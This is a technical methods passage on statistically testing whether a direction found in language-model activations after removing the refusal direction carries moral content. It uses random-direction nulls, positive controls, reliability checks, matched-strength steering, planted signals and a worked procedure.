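A direction that appears after an analyst removes the refusal direction may carry moral content, or it may be noise, leftover refusal or an artifact of the subtraction. Accuracy on held-out prompts can't distinguish between these explanations, because a probe that detects leftover refusal can also predict a moral label. Several further tests can each rule out a different explanation.

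### How large a cosine can arise by chance

Suppose a new direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a moral direction from another dataset. Whether that is high depends on the cosine that unrelated directions would have. The simplest comparison uses isotropic vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction, and Reblitz-Richardson puts their typical cosine in OLMo-3 at 0.012. Almost any direction estimated from activations would exceed that, because activations vary mostly along a few directions and estimated directions tend to align partly with those.

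A covariance-matched null allows for this by using random directions like those in the earlier variance measurements. To draw one, the analyst takes a sample of activations, subtracts their mean, multiplies each by a separate standard normal random number, and adds up the results. After a few thousand draws, the analyst finds the cosine that only 5% of the random directions exceed. The new direction fails if its cosine is lower.

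Reblitz-Richardson used both comparisons on OLMo-3's refusal direction. Its cosine with the direction from the same harmful-versus-harmless contrast in the base model was 0.155. That is 13 times the isotropic figure but only about twice the matched threshold of 0.070, so the base model has at most a weak precursor of refusal. For the cosine between refusal and moral judgement at the decision token, the matched thresholds were 0.41 in OLMo-3, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. Qwen's cosine of 0.32 is far above what isotropic vectors would give, but matched vectors often reach it.

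The values 0.070 and 0.41 probably differ because the two nulls are designed differently. The first seems to compare random draws with the fixed refusal direction, which has so little variance that the draws rarely align with it. The second compares random draws with one another. An analyst testing whether a new direction overlaps with refusal should keep the refusal direction fixed. Under that null, even OLMo-3's cosine of 0.10 between refusal and moral judgement might exceed chance.

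Two random draws typically have a cosine of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, so about 0.26 at OLMo-3's decision token. Reblitz-Richardson's main study treats any position with a ratio below 30 as unsuitable for testing whether a direction lies inside a moral subspace. The companion paper keeps this threshold only as a historical value, because small samples lower the ratio. With 64 samples the ratio cannot exceed 63, and a usable position may score 22 to 29. The newer rule compares the ratio with its value after shuffling each coordinate separately across prompts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. At the decision tokens of all four models, the ratio was only 4–8% of the shuffled value.

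Outlier coordinates can make even a matched null useless. In raw Qwen activations, the threshold for the cosine between two random directions was 0.995, so almost nothing could pass. Reblitz-Richardson tried two fixes when testing whether refusal lies inside the moral subspace. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls scored 0.10. After projecting out the outlier coordinates, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls scored 0.45–0.55, which reverses the conclusion. The companion paper recommends changing the token position or prompt format in such cases.

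### Showing that the test could have succeeded

A low score is evidence that a direction has little moral content only if a direction known to be moral would score high on the same test. Reblitz-Richardson made such positive controls from the three datasets used to build the moral subspace, by projecting each dataset's moral direction onto the span of the other two. On the tokens of the text in OLMo-3, these held-out directions had 0.52 to 0.64 of their length inside the span, above the threshold of 0.26 for random directions, so the test could detect moral content. Refusal scored only 0.14, which suggests it has little.

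At the decision token, the held-out moral directions, which are the positive control, scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 threshold for random directions. The test therefore has no power at that position, and a low score there doesn't indicate whether a direction is moral. This happens because there are only 14.7 effective dimensions, so a random direction typically has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length inside any three-dimensional subspace.

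Relying on the participation ratio alone would have ruled out a usable position, GPT-OSS's decision token. The ratio there was only 8% of the shuffled value, but the held-out moral directions still scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. A low ratio is therefore a reason to run the positive control, and the control's result should determine whether the position is usable.

### Whether the direction comes back

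Split-half reliability measures how much of an estimate is sampling noise. If the estimates from two random halves of the prompts have a cosine of c, the reliability of the full estimate, which has half as much noise variance, is

2c / (1 + c)

If directions estimated from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full estimate a reliability of 0.75. Low reliability also shrinks a direction's cosine with other directions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) states that an observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. By the same rule, two directions with a true cosine of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 would have an observed cosine of 0.3. Reblitz-Richardson used this correction to check the cosine of 0.155 between refusal and its precursor. Both reliabilities were 0.99 over 200 random splits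 and the corrected cosine was 0.156, so noise does not explain why it is low.

The analyst has to repeat the removal within each half of the data, because two halves that share one estimate of the refusal direction also share its errors. Even then, agreement between the halves shows only that the estimate is precise. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) makes this distinction for gene-editing data. It splits the cells with a given edit into halves, measures each half's shift from the same control average, and treats agreement between the shifts as a check on sampling alone. The harder test compares independent guides (the molecules that direct the edit) that target the same gene. The study's measure of directional coherence did not predict agreement between guides (the correlation was 0.006 in the larger dataset, after controlling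 for effect size).

For activations, the counterpart of a second guide is a set of prompts from an independent source. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how much that independence matters. Raj estimated directions for seven behaviours in four chat models and added them to the models' activations as the models ran. The average change in behaviour was 0.124 on new examples from the same datasets, against 0.125 on the examples used to choose the settings, and the two sets of results had a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj then estimated sycophancy directions in one subject area and tested them in another. Among the nine conditions with a clear effect in the original area, the median direction kept only 46.5% of that effect in the new one.

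A direction fails the transfer test if it does no better on the new source than matched random directions. A low cosine between the directions from two sources isn't a failure in itself. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, estimated directions for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Directions for the same behaviour differed clearly between kinds of prompt but worked about equally well. Poor transfer can also mean that one label covers two features, as with the two groups of sycophancy datasets that Mahadik and Skapars found.

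A direction that works on average can still fail on many individual samples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), every kind of prompt produced directions with the intended effect on average, but 29–43% of individual samples moved the wrong way. Braun also found that directions worked more reliably when the differences between paired training examples pointed the same way as their average, so poor agreement between them is a useful warning sign. The size of the activation difference is less informative. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this size and success in changing behaviour across 50 behaviours.

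Paraphrasing the texts takes less work as a way to check whether a direction depends on wording. Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions classified paraphrased texts at least as accurately as the originals. Accuracy was 0.677 on the paraphrases and 0.667 on the originals for one dataset, 0.967 on both for another, and 0.761 and 0.701 for the third.

### Comparing raw, projected and joint estimates

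The analyst should also compute the direction with no correction, with orthogonal projection and with a joint regression, then compare how much each one's score changes with refusal and with moral content. The table shows this comparison for the eight-prompt example. The first results column is the difference in score between refused and answered prompts with the same moral label. The second is the difference between morally wrong and other prompts with the same refusal status.

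| Estimate | Effect of refusal on the score | Effect of moral wrongness on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| After projecting out the refusal contrast | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Joint regression | 0 | 4.0 |

The raw direction responds more to refusal than to moral wrongness. The projected direction responds to refusal with the opposite sign, which is the "anti-refusal" signal that a tilted refusal estimate creates. This sign change between the first two rows is a warning that the subtraction went too far. If the effect of wrongness falls sharply instead, the analyst has probably overcorrected.

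The comparison should include the uncorrected version, such as the raw emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, because a correction can make results worse. Somekh and colleagues included uncorrected data when they scored five corrections on 1,796 associated and 1,179 unrelated gene pairs in fat tissue.

### Intervening at matched strength

A direction can be reliable, transferable and free of refusal even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, the analyst removes or adds the direction while the model runs, then does the same with random directions. If the pipeline removes five dimensions, the analyst should compare the result with removing five random ones.

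In one such test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgement direction at one layer, and the number of harmful requests the model refused rose from 62 to 74 out of 100. Removing a persona direction changed one decision, and removing each of five random directions changed none. The effect is therefore specific to the moral-judgement direction, but it has more than one possible explanation. Moral judgement may influence refusal, or the direction may lie close to whatever controls refusal.

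When directions are added to a model's activations, vectors of the same length can disrupt the model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive to some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches the strength of directions by KL divergence on unrelated prompts, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It compares a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, which had an average effect of 4.23, with three sets of 320 random directions.

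| Random directions | Spread of their cosines with the tested direction (standard deviation) | Effect that 5% of them exceed | Number with a larger effect than the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Within the first eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same pairs of examples, with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

For the last row, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. The tested direction narrowly failed this comparison at their strict threshold. But the four random directions that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies. Using more pairs doesn't prevent such near-copies, because random signs shrink the average's total length and its component along the tested direction by the same factor. Being outperformed by a near-copy is weak evidence against a direction,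 so analysts should report these cosines alongside the result.

Raj ran a similar control with shuffled labels and found an average effect close to zero. Every shuffle is as likely as its exact reverse, which nearly guarantees that average, so the spread of the individual shuffles is more informative. The number of random directions also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 draws and a correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03, which is why Luo and colleagues used 320 draws.

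Luo and colleagues also needed to show that a real direction could pass their full test, which includes the prompts on which steering works worst. A direction for switching from English to French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the direction against sycophancy did not.

Comparing a direction only with random ones can make its effect look more specific than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the vector's effect was 0.824, and no comparison direction of equal length exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the effect was 0.544, above the 0.175 for a random direction but below the 0.612 to 0.665 for three structured comparison directions. For a moral direction, the comparisons should include directions for refusal, sentiment and persona.

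A single random direction is also a poor baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths.

The choice of outcome measure can also produce a false result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a steering effect of 4.94 standardised units that fell to zero when the researchers reversed the answer coding, so the original effect partly reflected the answer labels. Counting changed replies is risky when the model is close to a tie between two answers. In Reblitz-Richardson's stricter test on Llama, the harm direction changed no replies, but random directions of the same length changed up to 61% or 83% of the near-tied replies, depending on the strength. The difference in log-probability between the two answers is a better measure because it shows the direction of small shifts.

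At the other extreme, an outcome near its ceiling has little room to increase. When Llama already refused nearly all requests, swapping moral content between them had erratic effects on refusal, although the same swaps consistently changed its moral judgements. The layer also matters. At layer 16, Llama appeared to respond much more to added harm than to removed harm, but this asymmetry disappeared at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is already determined by layer 16, so an analyst should intervene earlier.

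We can't tell from a direction's geometry what steering along it will do. Across 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour changed another, Raj found a correlation of only 0.29 between the effect and the cosine between the two behaviours' directions. The correlation was 0.04 when signs were ignored.

### Planting a signal of known size

If a pipeline finds no moral direction, the model may not have one, or the pipeline may have destroyed it. Planting an artificial signal in real data helps to tell these two cases apart.

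In *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017), Gerard and Stephens did this with 1,000 genes from human muscle samples. They split the samples at random, as in their test of chance differences, then added known effects to 10% or 50% of the genes. To make a gene look twice as active in one group, they randomly discarded half of its counts in the other. The effects were neither too easy nor too hard to detect.

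Gerard and Stephens call this a best case, because random labels are unrelated to the nuisance on average. A study of medical records, *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018), keeps the measured confounding. For each comparison of two treatments, it starts with 52 outcomes that neither treatment causes, then adds simulated cases so that one treatment appears to multiply the rate of each outcome by 1.5, 2 or 4. This gives 156 positive controls with known effect sizes.

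A version for activations could combine the two designs:

1. Take stored activations from prompts without moral content, including some that the model refused, for example because they lacked a necessary detail.
2. Give each prompt an artificial label that correlates with refusal as strongly as the real moral label does.
3. Choose a random direction v and add b·v to every activation with a positive label.
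4. Run the whole pipeline and record the cosine between v and the direction it finds, along with the share of b that survives.
5. Repeat with different values of b, including zero, and with directions that overlap with refusal to different degrees.

An analyst can estimate roughly in advance how closely the recovered direction should match the planted one. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100 and each group has 200 prompts. The noise in a difference in means then has a typical length of √(2 × 100/200) = 1. The table shows the approximate cosine between the planted and recovered directions when both groups have the same refusal rate. In the last column, the planted direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the refusal direction that the analyst projects out.

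| Planted size b | Nothing removed | Refusal projected out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The pipeline fails if it reports a direction too often when b is zero, the same fault that Nygaard and colleagues exposed with random numbers. It also fails if it recovers only signals much larger than the one the analyst expects. In the example, failing to find a signal of size 0.5 would be very weak evidence that none exists.

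A planted signal is simpler than a real one because it shifts every positive example by the same vector. The test may therefore overstate how well the pipeline would recover a moral signal that varies between topics.

### A worked procedure for moral judgement

Suppose a chat model refuses 60% of prompts about morally wrong acts and 20% of prompts about acceptable ones. An analyst wants to find the direction that separates wrong acts from acceptable ones. The sample sizes and cut-offs below are illustrative.

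1. Design the prompts. The analyst writes 60 templates, 20 from each of three independent sources. Each describes a wrong and an acceptable version of the same situation, with 10 variations of both, for 1,200 prompts in total. The prompts ask about an act instead of requesting help with it, which should reduce refusals. The analyst labels wrongness in advance, because a refusing model gives no verdict, and dropping those prompts would mean selecting on refusal. At the stated rates, the model refuses 360 of the wrong prompts and 120 of the acceptable ones. If any of the four combinations is nearly empty, the analyst needs different prompts, since no correction can supply the missing cases.

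2. Set aside test data. One source stays untouched until the end. In the other two, the analyst cross-validates by template and fits every later step on the training folds.

3. Estimate the direction without removing refusal. The analyst computes the difference between wrong and acceptable prompts separately among refused and answered ones, checks that the two differences point the same way, and averages them. On held-out templates, the analyst then measures how much refusal changes the score at a fixed moral label. If that is less than about a tenth of the effect of wrongness, this is the step at which to leave refusal in place and go straight to step 5.

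4. Otherwise, compare corrections. The analyst estimates refusal within each moral class, projects it out, and sets the result beside the raw and joint estimates. A useful correction brings the effect of refusal close to zero without reversing it and keeps most of the effect of wrongness. If none does, the analyst should keep the estimate from step 3 and report how strongly it responds to refusal.

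5. Run the nulls and controls. The direction should beat 1,000 covariance-matched random directions at a token position where held-out moral directions also beat them. The analyst measures its split-half reliability, repeating any removal in each half, and plants signals of about the size found. Only then does the analyst test it once on the reserved source.

6. Intervene on the model with its refusal mechanism intact. Refusal may be part of how moral judgement affects behaviour, so removing it here could hide a real effect. The analyst adds the direction at two modest strengths, before the layer where the model settles its answer, and measures the log-odds of "wrong" against "acceptable" with both answer orders. The comparisons are at least 300 random directions, plus those for refusal, sentiment and persona, all matched by KL divergence on neutral prompts. The analyst records changes in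 the refusal rate separately.

7. Decide what to claim. A direction that passes every step is a moral-judgement direction for this model and this kind of prompt. If it predicts wrongness on the reserved source but does not change verdicts, the analyst can say only that the information is readable. If the refusal direction changes verdicts just as much, the experiment has not separated moral judgement from refusal. If the pipeline finds nothing, the analyst can rule out only signals as large as the planted ones it reliably recovered.
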